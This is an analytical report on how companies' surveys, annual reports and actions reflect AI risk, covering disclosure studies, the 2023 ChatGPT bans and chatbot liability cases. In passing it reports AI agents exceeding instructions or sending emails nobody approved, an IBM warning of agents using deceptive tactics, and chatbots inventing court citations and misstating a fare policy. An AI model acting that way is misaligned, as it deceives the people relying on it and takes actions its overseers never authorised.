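Suppose 28 of 100 companies were already working on a risk the year before a survey listed it as an option. That year, ten of them ticked cybersecurity as the closest option and 18 ticked nothing. Once the risk is listed, all 28 tick it and the ten stop ticking cybersecurity. Although no company has changed what it does, the chart now shows a new concern at 28% and a ten-point fall in cybersecurity.

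People also tick items on a list that they wouldn't have mentioned unprompted. Inflection AI's *Taking no seriously* describes a survey of 101 people who hadn't used chatbots. Asked to explain why in their own words, most said they had no need for one. Moments later, they were shown a list of 25 possible reasons and endorsed many of them. The sample was small and consisted of individuals rather than businesses, but a finance director choosing from McKinsey's list of 15 risks is in much the same position. A tick may record a worry the director already had, or one that seemed reasonable only when the survey raised it.

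Both effects probably led more respondents to choose the renamed AI option in the Allianz barometer. No business survey of AI risk has published a test in which half the respondents saw the old list and half saw the new one in the same month.

### Who answers, and who pays for the survey

A probability sample gives every member of a known population a chance of selection, but an opt-in panel consists of people who signed up. No formula can measure how much panel members differ from everyone else. Even careful surveys of AI users have this limitation. The OECD states that its 2022–23 survey with Boston Consulting Group and the business school INSEAD was not statistically representative of each country's enterprises.

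Official surveys have this problem too, because firms can ignore them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that around 10% of the firms the Census Bureau contacted for its 2025–26 supplement replied, or about 117,000 businesses. With that many replies, the sampling error is about 0.2 percentage points. But if 16% of firms used AI, and 12% of users replied compared with 10% of non-users, the survey would show 18.6% using it. That is 2.6 points too high, more than ten times the sampling error. The Census Bureau corrects for differences in response by state, industry and size, but it can't correct for firms being more likely to reply because they are enthusiastic about AI.

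Many respondents don't know whether their company uses AI. When the Census Bureau tested its questions in 2023, some respondents worked in finance or accounting and weren't familiar with their firm's technical plans. In late 2025, about 10% to 11% of respondents answered "do not know" when asked about AI use. In 2023–24, firms giving that answer had 49 employees on average, compared with 19 at firms that said they didn't use AI. Respondents are more likely not to know in bigger organisations, which supply much of the evidence on AI risk.

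The Census Bureau also found more firms whose employees used AI for work (22.6%) than firms that reported using AI in a business function (17.9%). A respondent who doesn't know whether the company uses AI can't know whether its AI has leaked a file. Incident counts such as the 8% in McKinsey's trust survey may therefore be low partly because respondents don't hear about every incident.

Respondents may also adjust their answers to look good. Allen suggests that this bias has changed direction. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, companies worried about security, so staff may have hidden their use of AI. More recently, senior leaders may feel pressure to say they use it, as a sign of efficiency. Allen adds that researchers don't yet know whether the effect is large.

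Surveys of executives probably overstate how much companies do to mitigate AI risks and understate how much harm AI has caused them, because executives would rather say they are working on a risk than admit it harmed their company. If companies have also come under more pressure to appear responsible, some of the reported growth in mitigation since 2022 may only reflect a greater willingness to claim it.

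Companies that sell protection for AI agents paid for the EMA and Cloud Security Alliance surveys. McKinsey, KPMG, EY and PwC sell advice on the problems they ask about, and Allianz sells insurance. Sponsors can influence the results without falsifying any answers, because they help decide what to ask and which figure goes in the headline. In EMA's case, for example, the headline could use the 65% figure, which includes near misses, or the 29% who reported a measurable impact.

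Survey sponsors' commercial interests probably inflate the reported level of concern more than the trend, because a firm that wanted an alarming figure in 2024 also wanted one in 2026. The trend is less reliable when sponsors have a new product to sell. Security firms began asking about AI agents at about the time they began selling controls for them, so the lack of earlier figures doesn't show that the problem was absent.

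### What the 552 repeat respondents can show

The 552 people who answered McKinsey's survey in both 2025 and 2026 had results that matched the whole sample's, which partly answers these objections. Differences between those two years are therefore unlikely to come from a change in who responded, at least on the questions McKinsey checked.

Tinkoff and colleagues report the check in a footnote to their comparison of expected and actual job cuts, and don't say whether they repeated it for the risk questions. It covers one pair of years, in which adoption changed by only one percentage point and the composition effect was small. It can't be used to judge the trends from 2022 to 2025, when the share of AI users rose from 50% to 88% and the subject of the risk question changed twice.

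Comparing repeat respondents with the full sample cannot reveal a bias that both groups share. People who answer a McKinsey survey about AI twice are, if anything, more interested in the subject than people who answer once. Their agreement with the full sample makes the comparison between 2025 and 2026 more credible, but it does not show that either year's results are typical of companies in general.

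| Claim about change | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More companies use AI than in 2023 | Yes | British official figures rose from about 12% to 35% of firms with ten or more employees |
| Large American firms used more AI in August 2026 than in January | Probably | Same question, and the rise exceeds the sampling error |
| AI-using organisations managed more AI risks in 2025 than in 2022 | Yes, but the size is uncertain | Both surveys covered all AI, and newcomers should have lowered the average; the list grew |
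| American non-users worry more about privacy than in early 2024 | Probably, but the size is uncertain | The number citing it rose while the group shrank; the question changed |
| Inaccuracy was the top concern in 2023, ahead of cybersecurity | No | The three-point lead may be chance |
| Companies did less about AI security in 2023 than in 2022 | No | The question narrowed to generative AI |
| Unintended actions became a concern in 2025 | No | McKinsey had not offered the option before |
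| Concern about AI tripled between the last two Allianz surveys | No, though it probably grew | Allianz renamed the option |
| Companies lost trust in AI agents in August 2026 | Not shown | Different volunteers answered each month |

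## What companies write about AI risk in their annual reports

Annual reports are a more careful and more guarded record of AI risk than survey answers. A public company in the United States can face a fine or a lawsuit if it leaves a serious danger out of its annual report, so lawyers usually review the wording before investors see it. A manager who answers a survey carelessly faces no such penalty.

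### What companies must disclose

US public companies file their annual reports on Form 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. A false or incomplete filing can lead to SEC enforcement, shareholder lawsuits or criminal charges (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*). The SEC brought 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in its 2024 fiscal year.

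Companies have to list only material risks. Ragan's *More companies see new risks to reputation from AI*, an article for communications staff, defines these as risks "to which reasonable investors would attach importance" when they invest or vote. Suppose the invented insurer is listed and collects $5 billion a year in premiums. Honouring one wrong answer about burst pipes might cost it $30,000, which no investor would notice. If a regulator ordered it to reopen every claim the assistant closed in a year, that might cost $200 million, and investors would want a warning. Most of the AI errors that managers report in surveys are probably far too small to be material.

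The materiality threshold is hard to apply to AI. Bundschuh and Fassbach, an insurance broker and a lawyer who studied the fiscal 2025 filings of 26 large companies, ask when a known error in a language model becomes material but do not answer the question.

Lawyers have a reason to include more risks than disclosure rules require. If an insurer forecasts that its AI claims assistant will save $50 million and the savings don't appear, shareholders may sue, and the insurer can reply that it warned them the assistant might fail. White & Case's *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors*, a law firm's guide for the 2026 reporting season, therefore calls good risk factors "a form of free liability insurance". National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) describes the drafting as "inherently defensive".

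SEC rules discourage companies from listing risks that would apply to any company. Companies that list them anyway must put them at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors". The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, has complained that cautious firms "dump in the kitchen sink".

Tense also matters, because shareholders have sued companies for writing that something "may" happen when it already had. This probably explains a phrase in the investment firm Blackstone's 2024 filing, which warned that impostors using AI could gain access to confidential data, "and in some past instances have gained" it. The sentence doesn't make clear whether the past impostors used AI.

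### How many companies mention AI as a risk

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected the 10-Ks for the reporting years 2020 to 2024, more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies, and searched them for AI terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies with an AI term in the risk section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Nearly all of the increase came after 2022, when the share was about 6%.

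Of 385 random matches checked by hand, only two were about something other than AI. The search could miss a company that describes its AI in other words, so 43% probably slightly understates the share of companies that mention AI risk. The figure doesn't show how much each company writes about the subject, because one passing mention counts as much as three pages.

In annual reports for 2024, 26% of companies, or roughly 1,800, mentioned AI in the risk section but not in the business section. Only 7% did the reverse. Banks and property companies wrote about AI far more often as a risk than as part of their business. One explanation is that companies with little AI of their own still see dangers in it. Another is that the SEC has fined companies for "AI-washing", or exaggerating their use of AI, so a company takes much more legal risk by boasting about AI than by warning about it.

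More large companies now report AI risk. According to *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, by the business think tank The Conference Board, 72% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of 500 leading American companies, had reported a material AI risk in filings available by 15 August 2025, compared with 12% in 2023. Vien (2025), writing for Fortune, gives the 2024 figure as 58% and adds that The Conference Board defined AI broadly, including robotics and automation.

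The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), released in April, puts the share at 83% in December 2025, only four months after the 72% figure. The release doesn't explain the 11-point rise, which amounts to 55 companies. Some companies, including Apple and Disney, file in the autumn. If The Conference Board counted them as not disclosing AI risk in August, 55 late filings could account for the whole rise. If it left them out of the August percentage, the rise would require about two in five S&P 500 companies to file after mid-August, even if every late filing contained an AI warning. Most companies file in winter, so in that case The Conference Board probably changed how it counted.

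The British trend is similar. UK law also requires companies to describe their principal risks each year. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify passages from 9,821 annual reports by 1,362 UK listed companies. They counted a passage as a risk mention only if it attributed some harm or exposure to AI. The share of reports mentioning AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 4.8% in 2022, 9.8% in 2023, 30.4% in 2024 and 41.2% in 2025. Reports published in 2025 mostly cover 2024, the business year for which the American figure was 43%.

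To test the model, Jaworski and Sutton compared its labels with a person's on 474 passages. The model found 97% of the passages about AI risk, but 18% of the passages it labelled as risk were about something else. The sample also includes 292 investment funds, about a fifth of the companies. When a fund warns about AI, it may be referring more to its investments than to any software it uses.

Larger companies in Britain were also more likely to mention AI risk. In 2025, 68.6% of reports from the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, mentioned it. On AIM, the exchange's market for smaller companies, which has lighter governance rules, 6.4% did. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) reports a similar rise after 2023 among companies in the S&P Europe 350 index.

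### Which risks the reports name

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues closely read the filings of 50 companies: the ten largest American technology companies, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that first mentioned AI as a risk in 2024 and didn't mention it as part of their business. Two researchers independently labelled 444 sentences and agreed on 82% to 95.5% of them, depending on the category.

All three groups wrote most about legal risks, then competitive risks, then harms to society, and least about reputation. This order is more reliable than the sentence counts. The published average of 11 legal sentences per filing implies 550 across the 50 filings, which is more than the whole sample contained, so some sentences were presumably counted more than once.

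Legal risk is the largest category, but it includes liability, regulation, compliance costs and intellectual property, which the averages don't separate. Competitive risk mostly means falling behind rivals. A company that fears this has a reason to use more AI sooner, so a high "AI risk" count doesn't necessarily mean caution about AI.

The harms to society that companies mentioned most often were cyberattacks and fraud by other people using AI, and leaks from their own use of it. Non-technology companies wrote about opaque, biased or unreliable AI more often than technology companies did. The big technology companies tended to blame outsiders, such as customers who misuse their models or suppliers of faulty data.

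The Conference Board found a different order. In 2025, 38% of S&P 500 companies cited reputational risk from AI, more than any other type, and 20% cited cybersecurity risk. Both orders could be right, because The Conference Board counted companies and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues counted sentences. A company that ends one long paragraph about faulty AI with "which could harm our reputation" adds one to the count of companies citing reputational risk, but almost nothing to the count of sentences about it.

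The more detailed figures match the four concerns more closely. Forty-two companies warned about consumer-facing AI that makes errors, gives inappropriate responses or breaks down, a category that would include hallucinating chatbots. Forty warned that AI makes cyberattacks worse, and 18 mentioned weaknesses at suppliers. Forty-one cited changing regulation. Only six raised broader legal uncertainties, such as who pays when an autonomous AI system causes harm.

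Researchers can get very different totals from the same filings. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Unpacking the AI Risks Disclosed in 2025 SEC Filings*, the think tank Autonomy Institute found that 380 of the S&P 500 added or expanded text on AI risk in 2025 and that two in five companies disclosed cyber threats from AI. The Conference Board found half that share, 20%, for the same index in the same year. Even if "two in five" refers only to the 380 companies, the Autonomy Institute's figure is still about 30% of the index.

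The Conference Board's April release also includes a survey of 130 executives, mostly from American public companies. Asked which AI risks were most significant to their company, 58% named cybersecurity and data breaches, 33% privacy, 28% operational problems and 27% legal liability and litigation. The margin of error is about eight points. The survey offered liability as an answer, which McKinsey's general survey has never done.

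#### Ten categories in British reports

Jaworski and Sutton also sorted the risk passages into ten categories. The table gives the share of all reports each year that mentioned each category.

| Year | Strategic or competitive | Cybersecurity | Operational or technical | Regulatory or compliance | Reputational or ethical | Third parties and supply chain | Information integrity | Workforce impacts | Environmental impact | National security |
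|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.7% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2021 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2022 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 5.9% | 4.1% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 2024 | 19.6% | 17.8% | 18.3% | 15.2% | 11.2% | 7.5% | 7.3% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
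| 2025 | 27.4% | 25.7% | 24.2% | 20.5% | 15.9% | 12.2% | 10.4% | 8.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| Early 2026 | 50.1% | 53.4% | 51.6% | 46.3% | 35.4% | 32.2% | 21.2% | 20.6% | 4.7% | 3.8% |

The early 2026 row covers only the 339 reports that Jaworski and Sutton had collected by April. Companies that publish early may differ from the rest, so the jump from 2025 may shrink once the other reports arrive.

The model's categories agreed only weakly with the person's, with an average overlap of 0.33 on a scale where 1 means identical labels. For example, a passage scores 0.33 if the person marks it "cybersecurity" and the model marks it "cybersecurity", "operational" and "reputational", because they share one label out of three. Jaworski and Sutton say the model tended to add labels, many of them valid. The levels in the table may therefore be too high, and small gaps, such as the 1.5 points between cybersecurity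 and operational risk in 2025, are not meaningful.

Changes in the mix of risks may be more reliable, provided the model made the same kinds of mistake each year. In 2022 about a third of the reports that mentioned AI risk mentioned cybersecurity, and in 2025 more than three in five did. The share mentioning operational or technical risk, the category most likely to include hallucinations and misbehaving agents, stayed at about 60%. Concern about malfunctioning AI therefore grew only because more companies were discussing AI risk at all. Much of the cybersecurity text is about criminals using AI, for example to write phishing emails.

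### Why 83% and 68% can both be right

Saeri and colleagues reached a much bleaker result than The Conference Board. They gathered 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 more drawn at random from the next 900. These included an annual report from every company, as well as sustainability reports, AI principles and policies. A language model marked passages that acknowledged any of the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, and a person reviewed the result for every company and risk.

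Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no risks. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%.

One reason for the difference is where the companies are based. All S&P 500 companies file under American rules, but only 89 of the 200 companies in the global sample have their headquarters in the United States. The others include Chinese state banks and Saudi Aramco, which don't file a 10-K.

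Results also depend on which risks a study counts. The 24 categories in the MIT list describe harms that AI might do to people, organisations or society. If a company warns of new compliance costs, or of rivals who use AI better, The Conference Board counts that as an AI risk, but it fits none of the 24 categories. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found these two kinds of warning most often. They used the MIT list for harms to society, but had to add separate headings for legal, competitive and reputational risks.

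For example, Bundschuh and Fassbach include Berkshire Hathaway and McDonald's among the companies whose fiscal 2025 filings treat AI as a material risk, but Saeri and colleagues recorded none of the 24 risks for either company. Timing may also have contributed to the difference, since Saeri and colleagues finished their main search in mid-February 2026, before some companies had filed.

| Researchers | Whose documents | What counts as a mention | Share |
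|---|---|---|---|
| The Conference Board | S&P 500, as of December 2025 | At least one AI risk, including risks to the company itself | 83% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 100 largest companies in the world, early 2026 | At least one of 24 risks, in any public document | 68% |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | All 10-K filers, reporting year 2024 | An AI term in the risk section | 43% |
| Jaworski and Sutton | UK listed companies, reports published in 2025 | Harm or exposure attributed to AI | 41% |
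| Saeri and colleagues | 1,000 largest companies in the world (estimate) | At least one of 24 risks, in any public document | 38% |

### What experts fear and what companies acknowledge

Saeri and colleagues compared the companies' statements with ratings from the 272 specialists, who had judged how likely each risk was to cause severe or catastrophic harm by 2030. Catastrophic harm, the top of the scale, meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The table lists some of the risks and the share of companies that acknowledged each one.

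| Risk | 100 largest companies | 1,000 largest (estimate) | Among the experts' five most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% | Yes |
| Capability and robustness | 18% | 3.6% | No |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% | Yes |
| AI security vulnerabilities | 15% | 2.4% | No |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% | Yes |
| AI misalignment | 2% | 0.2% | No |
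| Multi-agent risks | 1% | 0.1% | No |
| Competitive dynamics (racing at the expense of safety) | 0% | 0.9% | Yes |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 0.0% | Yes |

Saeri and colleagues ranked 23 risks by severity and by how many companies acknowledged them, leaving out a 24th, AI welfare, because the experts' ratings for it had data problems. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.16, on a scale from −1 (reversed orders) to 1 (identical orders). With so few risks, the confidence interval is wide, from −0.54 to 0.28. The relationship could be weakly positive or moderately negative, but the interval rules out a close match.

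This mismatch is partly to be expected under disclosure law, because companies write for their own investors, whereas the specialists rated harm to the world. If a company gained enormous power through AI, its investors would not normally consider that a risk to their shares.

Companies' disclosures matched the specialists' ratings more closely when the harm would fall on the company itself. The specialists also rated how vulnerable each industry was to each risk on a five-point scale. Among the 100 largest companies, each extra point was associated with a 7.4 percentage point higher chance that a company acknowledged the risk. Even so, companies in industries rated "extremely vulnerable" to a risk did not acknowledge it 77% of the time. Companies that the specialists held most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it.

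Only two of the top 100 companies acknowledged misalignment, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and IBM, and neither statement appears in an annual report. Both companies develop general-purpose models, and none of the companies that only use or adapt other people's models acknowledged it. A 2024 Alphabet document on its safety framework says the framework may need additions to protect against "systems acting adversarially against humans". An IBM paper on AI agents warns of "misaligned actions", including "deceptive tactics to achieve the goal".

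### Agents in the filings

By 2026 many companies had reported in surveys that their AI agents exceeded instructions, but they rarely warned of this in documents for investors. The travel company Expedia is a possible exception. Its February 2026 filing listed agentic AI as a material risk, according to a personal blog post, *Expedia's 10-K named agentic AI. The board owns the threat now* (Jankowski, 2026). The list also included AI-powered competitors, so Expedia may have worried mainly about travellers using their own AI agents to book elsewhere, rather than about its own agents misbehaving.

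Other companies that use AI come closer to warning that it could take an action nobody wanted, but their warnings concern reliability and don't mention agents. The American bank PNC noted in its 2025 annual report that "humans in some cases are better able than highly automated tools" to spot abnormal data. The drug company Eli Lilly warned in its 2024 report that AI-generated recommendations "could be deficient".

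The clearest example in the MIT study's documents comes from Salesforce, which both sells and uses agents. In a report on responsible AI, it warned that its software could end up "sending emails that a sales manager may not have reviewed or approved". There, it can describe a small, specific failure without deciding whether investors would consider it material.

### Why the wording stays vague

Jaworski and Sutton graded how specific each risk passage was. The lowest grade, boilerplate, covers sentences that could appear unchanged in almost any report, such as "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business". A moderate passage names an area of risk, for instance "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations". A substantive passage explains how the harm could arise and gives concrete controls, named systems or targets. Their example is a company that sets aside £5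 million to bring three high-risk AI systems into line with the EU AI Act.

In 2025, 643 of the 1,561 British reports mentioned AI risk. Of those 643, 67 (10.4%) were graded substantive, 78.5% moderate and about 11% boilerplate. The substantive reports made up 4.3% of all 1,561. Each report received the grade that most of its passages had, so a report with one detailed passage and five vague ones would not have been graded substantive. The 4.3% figure therefore understates how many reports contain something specific.

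Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found boilerplate common in all three groups of American companies, but they had no systematic way to measure it. Autonomy Institute (2025) argues the opposite, that risk factors are "not merely boilerplate". The British grades fall between the two, with most companies naming a real area of risk but not saying how it could hurt them or what they are doing about it.

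One possible reason is that AI governance is immature, since a company can't describe controls it doesn't have. According to ISS-Corporate (2026), 24% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI policies or frameworks in 2025, and 22% disclosed board oversight of AI. *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026) reports that only 245 of more than 3,000 American companies disclosed any board oversight of AI. But these figures count only disclosures, so they don't distinguish companies that have no controls from those that don't disclose them. PwC's survey is better evidence because it asked companies directly, and it found that 5% had fully put in place all the data safeguards it asked about.

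Among British reports that mention AI risk, the share that discuss it substantively has stayed between 10% and 12% since 2023. If immaturity were the main cause of vague reporting, that share should rise as companies gain experience. However, newcomers could be hiding an improvement among companies that started earlier. In 2023, 9.8% of all reports mentioned AI risk, and by 2025 another 31.4% did. If a quarter of the first group now wrote substantively, compared with 6% of the newcomers, substantive reports would still make up 4.3% of all reports, or about 10.5% of those mentioning AI risk. Jaworski and Sutton don't publish figures that follow the same companies, so the steady share doesn't settle whether immaturity is the main cause.

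Fear of liability would make even companies with good controls equally vague. A general warning protects the company if something goes wrong, while a detailed one gives shareholders' lawyers evidence of what the directors knew and when. Bundschuh and Fassbach argue that a board that lists AI as a material risk has in effect conceded that it must monitor AI, and may be sued if it doesn't. They also say that insurers use specific risk factors to identify well-run companies when pricing directors' liability cover, which would reward detail. Bundschuh sells that kind of insurance, and the two give no prices to support this.

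The best evidence for the liability explanation comes from comparing how the same British reports described AI use and AI risk. Descriptions of use were substantive in 33.8% of the reports, more than three times the share for risk. The same people wrote both for the same readers, so neither a general dislike of detail nor the format of an annual report can explain the whole gap. Some of it may come from the grading, since naming a system is easier than explaining how it might fail and what would stop it.

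Companies may also be copying one another. In the law firm Goodwin's *Unpacking the AI Risks Disclosed in 2025 SEC Filings* (2025), partner Kaitlin Betancourt warned that companies "risk being the outlier" if they don't mention AI. Copying would fit the British figures for 2024, when the share of reports mentioning AI risk tripled in a year while the share describing the use of AI rose by less than 50%. But 2024 was also the first full reporting season after ChatGPT's release, and thousands of boards could have become worried independently. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to check whether companies adopted the wording of competitors or of other clients of the same law firm.

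Annual reports are a poor source of information about AI failures. Jaworski and Sutton's software tagged passages about actual harm from AI in only seven of the 9,821 British reports, and when they read those passages, they found that only four of the reports described a real incident. About half of McKinsey's respondents at AI-using organisations reported a negative consequence from AI in 2025 alone. Most such incidents are too small for an annual report, and a company may keep the larger ones quiet until it has to disclose them.

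The limits of annual reports don't fully explain these results, however, because Saeri and colleagues also searched documents with no materiality test. In those documents, 71 of the 100 largest companies described at least one measure to reduce AI risk, while 68 acknowledged at least one of the 24 risks. Companies rarely said which risk a measure addressed. They seem to find it easier to write about their AI committees and principles than about what could go wrong.

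Liability and imitation explain the pattern better than immature governance does, since they account for both the sudden spread of AI warnings and their lack of detail. A change in UK rules may test this. For financial years beginning in 2026 or later, boards that apply the UK Corporate Governance Code must declare whether their most important internal controls have worked. The rule doesn't mention AI, and it doesn't apply to AIM companies. If reports under the Code become more specific about AI in the first year, companies probably had the details already. Slow improvement over several years would fit immature governance better.

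## What companies did: bans, contracts and insurance

A company that blocks an AI tool its employees want, pays for a version with better contract terms, or compensates a customer probably takes AI risk seriously. A vague sentence about AI in an annual report is weaker evidence of concern, because adding one takes almost no money or effort.

### The ChatGPT bans of 2023

Amazon warned its employees in January 2023 not to upload information to ChatGPT and similar services, according to Fortune (2023). JPMorgan Chase restricted ChatGPT across the bank in February. By February 24, Bank of America, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo had banned it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Banks Are Cracking Down on AI-Powered ChatGPT* (2023).

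The bank bans are weak evidence that banks feared AI in particular. According to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan reins in workers' use of ChatGPT* (2023), no specific incident prompted JPMorgan's decision, which reflected its normal controls on outside software. Bank of America added ChatGPT to a routine reminder about unauthorised apps such as WhatsApp. Banks have to keep records of business messages, so their compliance departments tend to block unapproved software. ChatGPT was also less than three months old, and few bankers can have depended on it, so a ban caused almost no disruption.

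On 28 April 2023, Samsung Electronics banned ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chatbot at its Device eXperience (DX) division, which makes phones and home appliances, according to KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (2023). It did so because one of the engineers it had allowed to use ChatGPT to fix source code had uploaded confidential code to check it for errors. Samsung also barred employees from typing company information into such tools at home. The chip division restricted use without banning it entirely. Samsung threatened to fire offenders, according to Gordon's *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (2023), but called the restriction temporary.

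Apple restricted employees' use of ChatGPT in May 2023 and asked them not to use GitHub Copilot, which helps write code. OpenAI used what people typed into ChatGPT to train its models, so an employee who pasted in a secret might not be able to have it deleted.

Surveys from the time differ widely on how common such bans were. BlackBerry, which sells security software, surveyed 2,000 IT decision-makers in eight countries. Three-quarters said their organisations were banning generative AI applications or considering it, and 61% of those meant the ban to be long-term or permanent, according to Tech Newsday's *Many organizations want to limit employee access to AI, survey shows* (2023). The most common reason was the risk to data security and privacy (67%).

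The network equipment maker Cisco surveyed 2,600 privacy and security professionals for *More than 1 in 4 Organizations Banned Use of GenAI* (2024). Of these, 27% said their organisation had banned generative AI, at least temporarily, while 63% said it limited what data employees could enter and 61% said it limited which tools they could use. However, 48% admitted entering non-public company information into generative AI tools, which suggests the rules did not work very well.

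The share of organisations with bans fell from 28% in the 2025 edition of Cisco's survey to 7% in the 2026 edition, which was conducted in September 2025 (Cisco (2026)). The chart's caption also mentions limits on data entry, but far more than 28% of organisations had such limits in the 2024 edition, so the figure presumably counts either all organisations with bans or only those with both bans and limits.

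Cisco's sample nearly doubled between the last two editions, and new kinds of respondent may have lowered the share with a ban. But they can't account for the whole fall from 28% to 7%. If half of the 5,200 respondents resembled the previous year's, and everyone with a ban was in that half, only 14% of that half would have had one.

### What ended the bans

OpenAI launched a paid business version, ChatGPT Enterprise, on 28 August 2023, four months after Samsung's memo. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Enterprise* (2023) advertised "enterprise-grade security & privacy" and faster access to GPT-4, a model that paying consumers already had. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reported OpenAI's promise that businesses would own and control their data and that it would not train on their conversations. By January 2026 OpenAI had extended the training promise to all its business products,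 saying it would not train on customers' data by default, and customers of some versions could decide how long it kept their data.

OODA Loop's *Why companies including JPMorgan and Walmart are opting for internal gen AI* reports that JPMorgan replaced its restriction after 18 months with its own assistant, LLM Suite, which runs on OpenAI's technology. The bank had given it to 60,000 employees by then and to 200,000 within eight months of its release in summer 2024, partly because employees wanted it, according to JPMorganChase's *LLM Suite named 2025 “Innovation of the Year” by American Banker* (2025).

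Samsung took much longer. Its employees mainly used an in-house model called Gauss, and some group companies, such as the battery maker Samsung SDI, later relaxed their limits on ChatGPT, according to SamMobile. In June 2026, after a trial with about 2,500 employees, Samsung opened ChatGPT, Google's Gemini Enterprise and Anthropic's Claude to the whole DX division (Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*). The "temporary" restriction had lasted about three years and two months. According to OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026), every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea would also get access to ChatGPT and Codex, in one of OpenAI's largest business deployments to that point.

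The bans ended when companies could get similar models on different terms. OpenAI's commitments cover who owns the data, how long OpenAI keeps it and who can see it. They address leaks but not false answers. I would not credit the data terms alone, because the models also improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, and Samsung's executives talked mostly about speed and competitiveness when they opened access. But the terms seem to have been necessary, at least for companies that had started with a ban.

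Many companies still don't require clear contract terms from their AI suppliers. In Cisco's 2026 survey, only 55% of organisations did, although 81% said their generative AI suppliers were transparent about data and 79% said suppliers would adjust contracts or settings to limit their use of it. Cisco describes these terms in its summary as covering data ownership, responsibility and liability, but the relevant chapter lists ownership, usage rights and intellectual property. The share of companies with a contract clause on liability for errors could therefore be well below 55%.

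### Lawyers and consultants who trusted the output

Leaks led companies to change their contracts with suppliers, while false statements more often led to disputes with the people who had relied on them. The best-known early case involved a law firm.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against a Colombian airline, the passenger's New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for copies, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges they had falsely credited with the decisions. He saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but lawyers were already responsible for checking what they file. He also found that they had acted in bad faith by standing by the fake decisions after others had questioned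 them.

Some penalties have since been larger. In May 2025, a retired judge appointed to oversee disputes in *Lacey v. State Farm* ordered the law firms K&L Gates and Ellis George to pay about $31,100 towards the other side's costs over a brief with false citations.

In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed, without a court order, to repay the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000. An academic had found invented references in a report for the Australian government, which Deloitte had prepared partly with generative AI.

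In all three cases, the professionals who signed the work bore the cost, and the software's developer paid nothing. Professionals have long been responsible for work they sign, and the outcome would have been the same if a careless trainee had invented the references.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

Customers who rely on a company's chatbot are in a different position because they haven't promised to check its answers. The case usually cited is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

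Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it answered that customers could apply for the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could correct it.

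Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. The customer must show that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it was careless in making it, that the customer reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada had three answers, and all failed:

- It argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website.
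- It pointed out that the chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.
- It relied on the terms of its tariff, but never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

Air Canada had to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

Under this ruling, a company is responsible for its chatbot's statements, as it is for the rest of its website. The precedent is modest because a small claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. Rivers also didn't need to decide whether a clear contract term could have protected the airline, because the airline never proved its tariff terms.

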